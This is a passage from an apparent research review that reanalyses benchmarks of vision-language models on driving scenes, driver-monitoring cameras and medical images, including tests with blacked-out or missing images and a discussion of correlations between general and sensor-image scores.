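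| People | 93.3 | not tested | 69.5 | not tested |

GPT-4o answered the perception questions as well with black images as with real ones. Each question names the camera that recorded an object and gives the object's coordinates, and a model can use these to guess whether the object is turning or going ahead. Xie and colleagues conclude that vision-language models often produce plausible answers about driving from general knowledge and the wording of the question.

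That conclusion fits four of the seven models in the table. The other three lost between 20 and 37 points on perception, so their answers did depend on the image. Phi-3 and Qwen2-VL-72B fell below the 33% expected from guessing. They may have declined to answer, which would be the right response to a black image but would count as a wrong answer.

LLaVA-1.5's results suggest that random guessing is a poor baseline. Xie and colleagues found that it answered "going ahead" whatever the damage to the image. If the 13B version did so on every perception question, "going ahead" is the correct answer to half of them, and always giving that answer would score only ten points below the best model. With 200 questions, a score near 60% is uncertain by about seven points either way.

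Most models scored close to 25% on the behaviour task with the original images, while people got 69.5% right. These models couldn't do the task, so their scores could hardly fall when the images were blacked out. The behaviour results are therefore no evidence that models ignore the image.

Some of the gap between models and people may come from the coordinates. In a separate test on unusual road objects, *Automated Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models on Self-driving Corner Cases* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) pointed out an object either by its coordinates or by a red rectangle drawn on the image. GPT-4V scored 12.9 out of 100 with coordinates and 56.3 with the rectangle. A model that can't find the object in a DriveBench question will get the object's movement wrong even if it understands traffic well.

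### Damaged images and the grader

The 15 kinds of damage include darkness, fog, snow, rain, water on the lens, motion blur, failed cameras and compression errors. Xie and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as a grader model, which scored both the answer and the explanation from 0 to 100. Scores for three of the readers show how differently the same damage can look:

| Reader and task | Original | Damaged, average | Black |
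|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, planning | 75.8 | 75.4 | 73.2 |
| GPT-4o, prediction | 51.3 | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, planning | 61.3 | 63.1 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, prediction | 49.4 | 43.5 | 5.6 |
| People, behaviour | 69.5 | 54.1 | not tested |

When the images were damaged, people's scores fell by 15 points and GPT-4o's hardly changed. This doesn't show that GPT-4o is more robust than people, because its planning score was only about 2.5 points higher with the image than without it, so damage to the image could be expected to lower it only slightly. Qwen2-VL-72B's prediction score is better evidence of robustness, because it fell by 44 points without the image but only 6 with a damaged one. However, there were only 61 prediction questions, and refusals may again explain part of the 44-point drop.

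The models could often tell that something was wrong with the picture. When the question mentioned the damage, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 4 to 14 points for 14 of the 15 kinds of damage, and several models began to reply that they couldn't tell from such an image. Without that hint, they mostly answered as usual. In one scene with water on the lens, most answers listed traffic lights and pedestrians that the pictures didn't show. LLaVA-1.5 correctly identified weather effects 60% to 70% of the time when asked about them directly, yet it kept answering "going ahead".

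Models can still score high on planning questions without an image, because general advice such as keeping a safe distance suits nearly every scene. A grader that sees only the advice and a reference answer has little basis for marking it down. Xie and colleagues showed this with a single response, which scored 86 when the grader had the marking scheme and the correct answer, 65 when it also had the question, and 60 when it was also given a description of the objects in the scene.

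Older measures such as ROUGE-L, which counts the words an answer shares with the reference, were worse. They scored DriveLM's own driving model well above GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-72B, while the grader scored it below both. Xie and colleagues infer that the model had mainly learned the expected form of an answer. They recommend balanced questions and graders that are given information about the driving situation.

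### Moving scenes and rare objects

DriveBench left out many questions that need several frames, although drivers judge speed and intention from movement. *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026) tests models on sequences of images instead. The best model, Qwen-VL-Max, answered 57% of the questions correctly, compared with a human baseline of 62.5%. People did better when they saw the frames as an animation (65% at best) than as a collage (56%). The small gap between the model and the human baseline is less impressive because people missed more than a third of the questions, some of which may have no clear answer.

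Chen and colleagues built a test, CODA-LM, around rare objects, which often cause self-driving systems to fail. It contains 500 street scenes with unusual objects, such as construction vehicles, or unusual examples of common ones. Models had to describe everything that mattered to the driver, explain one object marked by a red rectangle, and suggest what to do. GPT-4 graded the answers against written references. When it chose the better of two answers, its choice matched people's 84% to 90% of the time.

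| Model | Whole scene | Marked object | Driving advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 57.5 | 56.3 | 63.3 |
| Gemini Pro | 25.2 | 51.4 | 27.4 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.5 | 41.1 | 57.2 | 48.5 |
| InternVL 1.5 | 38.4 | 61.5 | 41.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 19.3 | 42.1 | 23.2 |
| CODA-VLM (trained on similar scenes) | 55.0 | 77.7 | 58.1 |

GPT-4V's large lead on whole scenes and driving advice is probably overstated, because it drafted the reference answers that people then corrected. On marked objects, it scored about the same as much smaller open models. It scored 60.9 for vehicles but only 40.6 for pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. In one example, it mistook a bollard for a traffic cone, and LLaVA-1.5 mistook the same bollard for a crosswalk.

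CODA-VLM, the team's own model, was trained on more than 9,000 other scenes with answers written in the same way, so its scores partly reflect familiarity with that style. On a subset of the test, splitting the image into tiles raised its score for describing the whole scene from 53.7 to 57.5, but its score for driving advice rose only from 61.2 to 61.8. Better detection of small objects may not have been enough to improve the advice, or the grading may have missed the improvement. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and Chen and colleagues give no human score for comparison.

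More recent collections choose rare scenes automatically. For *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026), a language model listed the elements mentioned in the text that accompanies driving images, and each element received a rarity score called inverse document frequency. In its usual form, with N scenes of which n contain the element, this is

rarity = log(N / n)

The team ranked the scenes, checked them by hand and kept 1,000. An element that is rare in driving data may be common elsewhere. A deer on the road, for example, would get a high score, but the web has many photographs of deer. Such scenes are likely to be more out-of-distribution for a model trained only on driving data than for a general one.

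### Current general models at the wheel

*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested four of the newest general models more directly, by having them drive a Toyota Corolla around a 127-metre course of cones in a car park at up to 3.5 metres per second. The models received frames from two forward-facing cameras and chose the steering, speed and duration of each movement, while a person sat with a foot over the brake. Each model had up to three attempts within one conversation. The table shows how much of the course each model completed.

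| Model | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 100% | not needed |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9% | 10% | 45% |
| Grok 4.6 | 8% | 11% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 6% |

Eight of the eleven attempts ended at the first turn, and Ramabadran and colleagues attribute all eight to misreading the cones. Both lines of cones were easy to see, but the models placed the lane on the wrong side of the first diagonal line. GPT-5.6 Sol treated cone colour as marking the left and right edges, which was reasonable but wrong. The models lacked the rule for interpreting the cones, so this is a change in how images map to correct answers, P(y|x), rather than in how the images look.

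Reading the cones correctly didn't always help. Before its third attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol output a plan to ignore the colours and keep the line on its left, but then drove nearly straight and failed in the same place. Claude Fable 5.1 reached a similar conclusion, turned left and got past the corner. The team also lists delay as the main cause of one of Grok 4.6's failures at this turn, so the count of eight probably overstates vision's role.

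Delay matters because the car keeps moving while a model processes images. GPT-6 Astra, the fastest model, typically took 4.9 seconds after its last action to give its next driving command, and by then the car had moved about four metres since the camera took the latest frame. At 50 km/h, a car would travel 68 metres in 4.9 seconds. GPT-6 Astra's finish is still an advance on the 2023 tests, in which models had trouble naming the next action from a single picture. But each model had only one trial, and different software connected each company's models to the car.

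### Systems trained to drive

Results for general models are weak evidence about systems trained to drive. A vision-language-action model, for instance, starts from a vision-language model and learns to output a path or control commands. It may use video from several cameras, and it has no multiple-choice options to guess from, so GPT-4o's score on black images doesn't apply to it. The camera's limits still apply, and the model may also have trouble with anything missing from its training data.

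*ReactBench-AD* (2026) tested how driving models react to an object that appears in the car's path. Four vision-language-action models and two world-action models, a related type of driving model, reacted weakly, often barely at all. Models of these kinds lead the usual driving benchmarks, which consist mostly of uneventful driving. A short round of fine-tuning on edited scenes taught one of the models, ReCogDrive, to brake much better, and the improvement extended to unfamiliar objects and fully real scenes. Since so little training fixed much of the problem, the model had probably lacked examples of emergency braking more than the ability to see the object.

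Results from simulated driving are similar. *BLUE* (2026) reports results on Fail2Drive, a test with rare situations such as animals crossing and fully blocked roads. The driving system TFv6 completed 93.3% of the familiar routes and 70.7% of the unfamiliar ones, while BevAD completed 83.3% and 68.7%. Both systems still handled most of the rare cases, though the simulator's graphics were familiar to them.

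A model trained on a small driving dataset can do worse than a general model on images from outside that dataset. Dolphins, one of the two driving models tested in DriveBench, was trained on a different collection of street recordings. It scored 9.6 on perception and 8.8 on behaviour, compared with 35.4 and 45.4 for GPT-4o. The other driving model, DriveLM's own, also scored lower than GPT-4o, with 16.9 and 42.8, even though DriveBench took its scenes from DriveLM's training data and the model had probably already seen them.

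None of these studies tests a commercial system trained on recordings from a large fleet of cars. Such a system's training data includes far more rain, glare and unusual objects than the data used to train DriveLM or Dolphins, so their scores are a poor guide to its performance.

### Cameras that face the driver

Cabin cameras are used to detect closed eyes, yawning, a phone in the hand or a missing seat belt. Many use near-infrared light so that they work at night without dazzling the driver. These cameras record reflected light, unlike thermal cameras, so faces and hands keep their familiar outlines but lose their colour.

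Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of general models in *InCarEmo*. They filmed 25 people in parked cars, and some of them acted out tiredness or distraction in 500 short clips. The general models answered questions about video frames zero-shot. The table gives accuracy, with the F1 score in brackets. F1 combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. Here it appears to be averaged over the categories, so a model that misses some of them scores badly.

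| Model | Fatigue | Distraction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.9% (20.0) | 49.5% (30.2) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.4% (27.9) | 37.0% (25.0) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.1% (65.5) | 61.2% (42.0) |
| Small model trained on these clips | 84.6% (80.4) | 81.1% (81.2) |

The small model computes measurements of fatigue, such as the height of the eye opening divided by its width and the share of frames in which the eyes are closed. Yawning and eye closure are largely changes in shape over time, so a program that measures those changes has an advantage over a general model that sees a few frames.

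Its lead may be overstated, however. All four fatigue percentages correspond to whole numbers of clips out of 227 (192/227 is 84.58%, for example). That is nearly all of the 230 fatigue clips, but Yang and colleagues describe a test set of one tenth of the data. Unless they trained the model several times, holding out a different part of the data each time, some of its test clips were also training clips. The general models' scores don't have this problem, but acted yawns in a parked car are probably easier to recognise than real drowsiness.

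The paper doesn't specify whether these tests used colour or infrared video. In a separate test of six emotions, the CLIP encoder reached 47.4% on infrared images and 24.2% on colour ones, so infrared isn't clearly harder to read. Yang and colleagues call the infrared images thermal and say they show patterns of heat in the face, but the only camera they describe is a dashboard camera, which normally records near-infrared light rather than heat. GPT-4o recognised 57.6% of the emotions from colour video and 75.6% when it also had the dialogue. GPT-4o had written that dialogue to convey the emotions, so the second figure is a poor measure of how well it reads faces.

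Describing what a driver does is a finer task. Lerch, Mulugurthi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language Models for Driver Monitoring Systems*, had three open video models describe actions from Drive&Act, a collection of recordings from inside a car. A GPT-4o grader rated each description for accuracy, completeness, conciseness and relevance, and the team averaged the four. The best model, InternVideo2.5, had these scores before and after fine-tuning on Drive&Act:

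| Test | Accuracy | Completeness | Conciseness | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad descriptions, zero-shot | 49.8 | 48.5 | 86.8 | 55.4 | 60.1 |
| Broad descriptions, fine-tuned | 90.5 | 85.5 | 99.0 | 90.4 | 91.3 |
| Detailed descriptions, zero-shot | 45.8 | 32.2 | 62.2 | 55.5 | 48.9 |
| Detailed descriptions, fine-tuned | 73.6 | 68.2 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 79.8 |
| Another dataset, zero-shot | 71.4 | 45.1 | 86.9 | 61.2 | 66.1 |
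| Another dataset, fine-tuned on Drive&Act | 71.0 | 66.3 | 94.4 | 73.7 | 76.3 |

The zero-shot averages overstate the model's ability, because a short but wrong description still earns points for conciseness. The last two rows matter most to a manufacturer, whose cars will have different cameras and drivers. Fine-tuning made the descriptions of the new recordings fuller and more relevant, but no more accurate. Lerch and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the ten-point rise that the training generalises well.

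The models received about one frame per second, which makes it hard to tell opening a bottle from closing it. They also received only colour video, although both datasets include infrared recordings, so neither study measured how well a general vision-language model reads the near-infrared images that a cabin camera produces at night.

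## Why do models misread these images?

A wrong answer about a scan or a heat map can have its origin at any stage between the image and the words. Researchers have proposed four main causes:

- The encoder doesn't extract the features that the question depends on.
- The encoder extracts them, but the projector and the language model don't link them to the right words.
- The model misunderstands the names of the categories it has to choose from.
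- The model answers from the language prior, so the image has little influence.

Any of these causes can produce the same wrong answer. *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Large Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, CVPR 2025) tested the first three.

### Near-chance scores on medical and molecular images

Zhang and colleagues tested 15 models on zero-shot classification of 20 datasets. Eleven of the datasets contain photographs, drawings, satellite images or computer-generated pictures. Gemini 1.5 averaged 81.6% on these and GPT-4 averaged 70.9%, compared with 11.5% for guessing. One of the eleven, SVIRO, shows computer-generated views of a car's rear seats. Gemini 1.5 scored 88.3% on it, close to the 92.0% scored by the best specialised program.

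The other nine datasets are medical or molecular. Four are versions of DrugOOD, in which the model has to predict whether a molecule is active against a biological target. The table includes one of those four.

| Dataset (percentage correct) | LLaVA | Gemini 1.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | Guessing | Best specialised program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph-node tissue (Camelyon17) | 50.8 | 48.5 | 47.2 | 45.2 | 50.0 | 94.8 |
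| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 36.3 | 57.1 | 48.7 | 28.8 | 14.3 | 96.5 |
| Chest radiographs (NIH-Chest) | 8.9 | 13.4 | 9.8 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 29.4 |
| Chest radiographs (XCOVFour) | 43.1 | 39.0 | 19.0 | 30.3 | 25.0 | 95.5 |
| Lung CT (CT-XCOV) | 50.9 | 50.3 | 52.6 | 51.5 | 50.0 | 93.0 |
| Molecules (DrugOOD) | 62.3 | 51.9 | 50.4 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 82.1 |

Zhang and colleagues call these results near-random, and those for the lymph-node and CT images are. On skin lesions, Gemini 1.5 scored 57.1%, four times the chance level. But about two-thirds of the images in the full HAM10000 dataset show ordinary moles, so if the test kept that proportion, always answering "mole" would have scored higher.

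### Do models misunderstand the category names?

To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues expanded the prompts with an introduction to the field and an explanation of what each category means and looks like. The longer prompts rarely helped. Gemini's average over the nine datasets rose by 1.4 points and LLaVA's fell by 4.6, although LLaVA gained 25.8 points on skin lesions. GPT-4's average fell by 22.8 points, and on one set of molecules it dropped from 50.4% to 5.0%. Guessing between two categories would score about 50%, so GPT-4 had probably stopped naming a category at all, in which case its fall is not evidence of how well it understood the categories.

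In a second check, GPT-4o wrote questions about the text of the prompts and scored other models' answers from 0 to 10. Gemini 1.5 and Qwen2-VL averaged between 9 and 10, while randomly shuffled answers averaged 3 or less. However, GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, averaged between 3.3 and 6.7, so some of the questions must have been easy. A model can also understand a sentence about tumour cells without being able to recognise the cells in an image.

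A newer experiment suggests that descriptions can help. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, tested Google's MedGemma on photographs of skin diseases. They varied the text that accompanied the disease names:

| Text in the prompt (percentage correct) | Fitzpatrick17k | PAD-UFES-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Names only | 16.7 | 46.2 |
| Each name with its own description | 24.0 | 52.2 |
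| General skin-disease text of the same length | 16.7 | 36.4 |
| Each name with another disease's description | 12.7 | 15.6 |

The content of the descriptions made the difference, since general text of the same length didn't help. MedGemma could describe lupus in detail when asked, yet it misdiagnosed nearly all the images of lupus, so its errors weren't simply due to ignorance of the disease. The descriptions probably helped because the model could match a word like "reddish" to an image more easily than it could match the name of a disease. If so, the experiment is better evidence of a weak link between visual features and words than of a misunderstanding of the names.

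### Does the encoder extract the right features?

Zhang and colleagues tested the encoder with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from the encoder's output while the encoder itself stays unchanged. If z is the list of features for an image, the probe computes a score for each category k and picks the highest:

score(k) = w_k · z + b_k

Training on labelled images sets the weights w_k and b_k. The probe only adds up weighted features, so if it scores well, the features must already separate the categories fairly cleanly. The table compares a probe on CLIP's features with the zero-shot results.

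| Dataset (percentage correct) | Probe on CLIP | CLIP zero-shot | GPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung CT | 83.0 | 50.0 | 43.2 | 49.8 |
| Skin lesions | 84.0 | 21.9 | 53.0 | 41.0 |
| Chest radiographs (NIH-Chest) | 74.0 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 7.8 |
| Molecules | 76.0 | 29.2 | 42.1 | 50.5 |
| Satellite images | 100.0 | 21.1 | 22.0 | 26.8 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that feature extraction is unlikely to be the bottleneck. The CT result supports this conclusion, because it has only two categories and the probe did far better than any of the models.

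Two other rows are harder to believe. The probe scored 74.0% on NIH-Chest and 100% on satellite images, while the best specialised results listed in the same paper are 29.4% and 38.0%. The probe may have been given easier versions of these tasks, with fewer categories. In a separate experiment with simplified categories, GPT-4 scored 63.4% on NIH-Chest, so the probe's lead there could be about 10 points in a fair comparison, instead of 68.

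The probe also had labelled images to learn from, while the models had none. Only OpenAI and Google can probe the encoders of GPT-4 and Gemini. Zhang and colleagues write that the encoders of open models performed about as well as CLIP, but they give figures only for CLIP. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), argued instead that most newer models extract better features than CLIP. That is plausible for photographs, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test it on scans.

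### The case for a weak link

Zhang and colleagues largely rule out the other two explanations and blame what they call a mapping deficiency. They think the models were trained on too little specialised data to connect visual features with the meanings of the categories.

They also tested this more directly by putting labelled example images in the prompt. With eight examples, GPT-4's score on the XCOVFour radiographs rose from 45.3% to 84.3%, and Gemini's on lung CT rose from 54.3% to 81.3%. Neither model improved consistently on molecules. Examples in a prompt don't change the encoder, so its features must already have contained useful information about the radiographs and CT scans. But a labelled example also shows what a category means and how to answer, so the experiment can't show whether the earlier errors came from a weak link or a misunderstood category.

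CLIP's results suggest that the link between image features and words is already weak after training on captions, which rarely mention what matters in a scan. CLIP has no projector or language model. It picks the category name that best matches the image, and it scored 50.0% on lung CT, while the probe got 83.0% from CLIP's features. A better projector alone therefore wouldn't fix the weak link.

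### What newer tests of the encoder found

To remove the advantage that a probe gets from labelled images, Wang and colleagues compared MedGemma with its medically trained encoder, MedSigLIP, without giving either one labelled examples. MedSigLIP chose the disease name that best matched each image. However, MedGemma's earlier training had included PAD-UFES-20, one of the four datasets.

| Skin dataset (percentage correct) | Encoder alone | Complete model | Probe with 8 labelled images per disease |
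|---|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt | 24.2 | 16.5 | 28.7 |
| eSkinHealth | 26.5 | 13.4 | 38.8 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 28.4 | 16.7 | 38.4 |
| PAD-UFES-20 | 55.4 | 46.9 | 53.3 |

The encoder scored 10.3 points higher on average than the complete model, so MedGemma fails to use some of what its encoder extracts. This is better evidence for a fault after the encoder than Zhang and colleagues had. But the encoder scored below 30% on three of the four datasets, so using its output fully wouldn't be enough to make diagnosis reliable.

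The results for other kinds of medical image also depend on labelled examples. With eight labelled images per category, a probe scored 59.3% on chest radiographs, compared with 36.1% for MedGemma. With one per category, the probe scored 24.6%.

Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Hype*, attribute more of the errors to the encoder. They attached probes to every layer of 14 medical models and tested them on breast ultrasound, lung CT and chest radiographs. The projector changed the probes' accuracy very little. The encoder and the language model varied much more from model to model, and Zhu and colleagues consider these two the main bottlenecks.

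They then fine-tuned models on each dataset and compared them with an encoder trained directly to classify the same images. On chest radiographs, the complete MedGemma 1.5 scored 70.0% after fine-tuning, and a probe on its encoder scored 69.9%. Training the encoder directly raised the score to 85.2%. ShizhenGPT showed the same pattern, with 73.7% after fine-tuning, 74.5% for the probe and 88.3% for the directly trained encoder.

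These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments test models at different stages of training. Zhang and Wang and their colleagues tested models without fine-tuning them for the task, when the link between image features and category names is weak. Fine-tuning strengthens that link, and the complete model then does about as well as a probe on its encoder. After that, the quality of the encoder's features limits performance. On this reading, the weak link explains much of the zero-shot failure on medical images, but strengthening it would still leave errors caused by the encoder.

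Other studies add smaller pieces of evidence:

- *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) describes how a projector can lose visual details or make distinct features hard to tell apart. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that this matters little for broad diagnoses, but it could matter for locating a small lesion.
- *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined photographs on which a model's answers hardly depended on the picture. Linear probes could still read relevant information from the encoders of six models.
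- *MedProb* (2026) put probes inside the language models of Llama 3.2 Vision and Qwen3-VL, and they answered about 81% of medical questions correctly. At that stage, the features can also reflect the question, so the probes may have learned which answers usually go with which questions.

None of these experiments used thermal images or depth maps. The closest evidence is that GPT-4o misread depth maps after helping to write questions that explained what they measure. This also suggests that the model has the relevant knowledge but connects it poorly to the image.

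### How the language prior takes over

Bayes' rule shows how the language prior, which comes from the question's wording, should combine with the image. For an image x, a question q and a possible answer y,

p(y | x, q) ∝ p(y | q) · p(x | y, q)

The first factor on the right is the prior, and the second is how well the image fits that answer. Suppose the question makes pneumonia four times as likely as a healthy lung. The image then has to favour a healthy lung by more than four to one to change the answer. An expert might find twenty-to-one evidence for a healthy lung in the scan, while a model with poor features or a weak link might find only two-to-one evidence and answer "pneumonia".

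Models don't calculate this explicitly, but the rule shows why the language prior often acts alongside the other causes. The less information a model gets from the image, the more its answer depends on the question's wording. The repeated answers of 37°C in ThermEval and GPT-4o's unchanged perception score on DriveBench's black images fit this account.

Wang and colleagues tested the prior by hiding the main lesion in 200 skin images. MedGemma still gave a diagnosis for 88% of them, usually basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer that it also overdiagnosed in intact images. They also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. When MedGemma answered directly, only 2.85% of its attention went to the image. But a small share can still carry the decisive information, and they acknowledge that proving a causal effect would take further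 experiments.

Models can also give the usual answer to a picture from memory instead of reading the image. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports that many models keep the same answer to a classic optical illusion even after a change to the image makes that answer wrong.

### Medical questions without their images

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from multiple-choice questions published by two medical journals, 743 from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and 1,141 from *JAMA*. Most questions combine a short case description with one or more images. Clinicians selected 175 NEJM questions that they agreed no one could answer without the image. These have five options, so random guessing scores 20% on average. The table gives results for five of the six models.

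| Model (percentage correct, with image / without) | NEJM | JAMA | 175 questions that need the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 / 67.6 | 86.6 / 82.9 | 66.3 / 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 / 65.0 | 84.8 / 74.9 | 67.4 / 37.1 |
| o3 | 80.9 / 67.0 | 84.8 / 82.7 | 61.7 / 37.7 |
| o4-mini | 75.9 / 66.5 | 80.5 / 78.4 | 58.9 / 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 / 37.3 | 69.9 / 68.9 | 46.3 / 3.4 |

Removing the images lowered GPT-5's JAMA score by only 3.7 points, so its score of 86.6% mainly measures medical reasoning from text. The 28.6-point drop on the selected questions shows that the model does use images when a question requires them.

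Removing the images lowered GPT-4o's accuracy more than GPT-5's, both on these questions and on NEJM as a whole. But GPT-4o often refused to answer the selected questions without the image, which is sensible but counts as wrong, so its larger drop doesn't mean that it reads images better.

### Descriptions of images that don't exist

Many models describe images they never received. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, 200 questions about non-existent images, including scans, licence plates and paintings. On average, the models answered without mentioning the missing image or any uncertainty more than 60% of the time. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

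GPT-5 wrote a normal report for a missing chest radiograph. Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed an acute stroke from a missing brain scan and named the artery involved. In a separate experiment, the team falsely told Gemini 3 Pro that an image was attached and asked for a diagnosis, 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image. It named diseases more often than it reported a normal result. When prompts didn't claim that an image was attached, models noticed the missing image more often in consumer apps than through the programming interfaces that researchers use.

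The team then removed the images from six established tests and calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

Four models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average when the images were removed. This ratio, called the mirage score, makes models look less reliant on images than they are when questions have few answer options, because random guesses are often correct. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 68% with images and 50% by guessing at random without them has a mirage score of about 74%.

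The results are more informative for two medical tests with five answer options per question. The last column gives the scores with images after the team removed every question that at least one of the three models had answered correctly without the image.

| Test and model (percentage correct) | With images | Without images | Remaining questions, with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 41.1 |
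| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 39.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 52.3 |
| MicroVQA (microscopy), GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 15.4 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 22.1 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 23.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro scored highest with images and lowest without them, so it gained the most from seeing them.

The last column is an imperfect measure of vision. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of questions (1 − 0.8³), so the method removes many questions because of lucky guesses. It also keeps questions whose wording misled all three models, which may be why GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA was below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating these scores as absolute.

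Researchers fine-tuned a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray test. Without seeing any X-rays, it beat the leading vision-language models on new questions from the same test and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. This shows that ReXVQA's questions contain strong clues to their answers. The vision-language models may not have used those clues, since they weren't trained this way.

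Asadi and colleagues suggest that models learn such shortcuts because training rewards the correct next word, however the model arrives at it. GPT-5.1 scored lower on three tests when the prompt said that the image was missing and asked for a guess. Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that models answer differently when they behave as if an image were present, but the prompt may also have made the model more cautious. *Mirage Probes* (2026) examined the internal activity of two open models and found patterns consistent with two processes, one involving imagined visual content and the other involving only the text.

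### What a 15-point difference measures

Suppose a model answers 70% of four-option questions correctly with the image and 55% without it. The 15-point difference measures the image's net benefit on these questions, not how often the model used the image.

Let a be the percentage of questions the model gets right both ways, b the percentage it gets right only with the image, and c the percentage it gets right only without it. Then

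a + b = 70
a + c = 55
b − c = 15

If the image never leads to a new mistake, a 15-point gain in accuracy means that it corrects the model's answers on 15% of the questions. But the image could also correct as many as 45% and lead to new mistakes on 30%, which would change whether the answer was right on 75% of the questions. Researchers need the results for each question to find out which case is closer to the truth.

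Removing the image shows that the model could score 55 of its 70 points without it. The model may still have read some of those answers from the scan when it had one and worked them out from the text when it didn't.

Some of the 55% also comes from lucky guesses. With four options, the guessing formula used earlier for depth maps implies that the model could work out 40% of the answers without the image and 60% with it, a gain of 20 points. This estimate assumes that the wrong options are equally plausible, which they rarely are. Refusals can also inflate the gain, because a model that declines to answer without an image will seem to depend on the image more than it does.

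### When is guessing from context legitimate?

Doctors interpret scans alongside a patient's age and symptoms, which affect how likely each diagnosis is. A model that ignored this information would perform worse, so a high score without images could reflect good medical reasoning. This is a fair defence of the JAMA results, since clinicians who reviewed that test judged most of its questions answerable from the text.

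The defence works less well for the 175 questions that clinicians had selected because the text contained no useful clues. Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, which should have made the right answer easier to find if GPT-5 had been reasoning from the patient's details. Its score rose from 66.3% to 90.9% with the image, but fell from 37.7% to 20.0%, the chance level, without it. Its earlier above-chance score without the image must have depended on the original options, perhaps because it had seen the published questions in training or because some diagnoses are more often correct when listed with certain others.

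Even legitimate guessing can mislead a doctor who asks a model for a second opinion on a scan. If the model bases its answer on the patient's history, the doctor may count the history twice, once directly and once as apparent evidence from the image.

Changing the image while keeping the text is a better test of whether a model weighs the image properly. Gu and colleagues did this for 40 questions, replacing each image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5 scored 83.3% on the original questions and 51.7% on the altered ones. The researchers see the drop as a sign of brittle visual understanding, although they note that the new images may have been harder to read. But a model that ignored the image would have kept its old answers and got nearly all the altered questions wrong. GPT-5 got about half of them right, so the image clearly influenced its answers, though not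 reliably.

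## Do general perception and instruction-following scores predict performance on these images?

Most published tests of vision-language models use photographs, and the two early tests of sensor images seem to disagree about how well scores on photographs predict performance on images such as scans and thermal images. Zhang, Huang and colleagues wrote in *MULTITRUST* (June 2024), which reused BenchLMM's images, that results on sensor images are "approximately correlated" with general capabilities, including perception and instruction following. Cai and colleagues wrote in BenchLMM that doing better on common photographs does not guarantee doing better on other kinds of image.

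General scores can correlate with scores on sensor images across many models without guaranteeing that the higher-scoring of two models will also do better on sensor images. In BenchLMM, InstructBLIP-13B scored 16.1 points higher than LLaVA-13B on photographs but 4.1 points lower on sensor images, which is enough to rule out a guarantee. For someone choosing a model, the strength of the correlation matters more than the lack of a guarantee.

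MultiTrust reports a correlation of 0.60 between models' general capabilities, based on the benchmarks MMBench and MME, and their overall trustworthiness. This doesn't show how well general capabilities predict performance on sensor images, because trustworthiness covers 32 tasks on truthfulness, safety, robustness, fairness and privacy, and only one of them uses sensor images. In several safety tasks, a model also earns credit for refusing, whereas a model that refuses to answer questions about X-rays gets no score for them.

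### How strong is the correlation?

Neither team reported a correlation between general scores and sensor scores, but their published results are enough to calculate one. Nine open models have complete scores in BenchLMM. Across these nine, the Pearson correlation between the photograph score and the average over the five kinds of sensor image is 0.63. The usual 95% interval for a correlation r from n models comes from

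artanh(r) ± 1.96 / √(n − 3)

after converting both ends back with the tanh function. For nine models, the interval runs from −0.06 to 0.91, so the data fit anything from no correlation to a very close one. The nine models also belong to only four families, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

MultiTrust has more models, and 19 of them have both perception scores and complete sensor scores. Its perception test used yes-or-no questions about the objects, attributes and scenes in ordinary images. The correlations in the table were calculated from the published scores and are not results from either paper.

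| Scores compared | Models | Correlation | 95% interval | Without the weakest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BenchLMM: photographs and five kinds of sensor image | 9 | 0.63 | −0.06 to 0.91 | 0.41 (8 models) |
| MultiTrust: perception and five kinds of sensor image | 19 | 0.49 | 0.04 to 0.77 | 0.09 (16 models) |
| MultiTrust: perception and all seven categories | 19 | 0.66 | 0.30 to 0.86 | 0.31 (16 models) |

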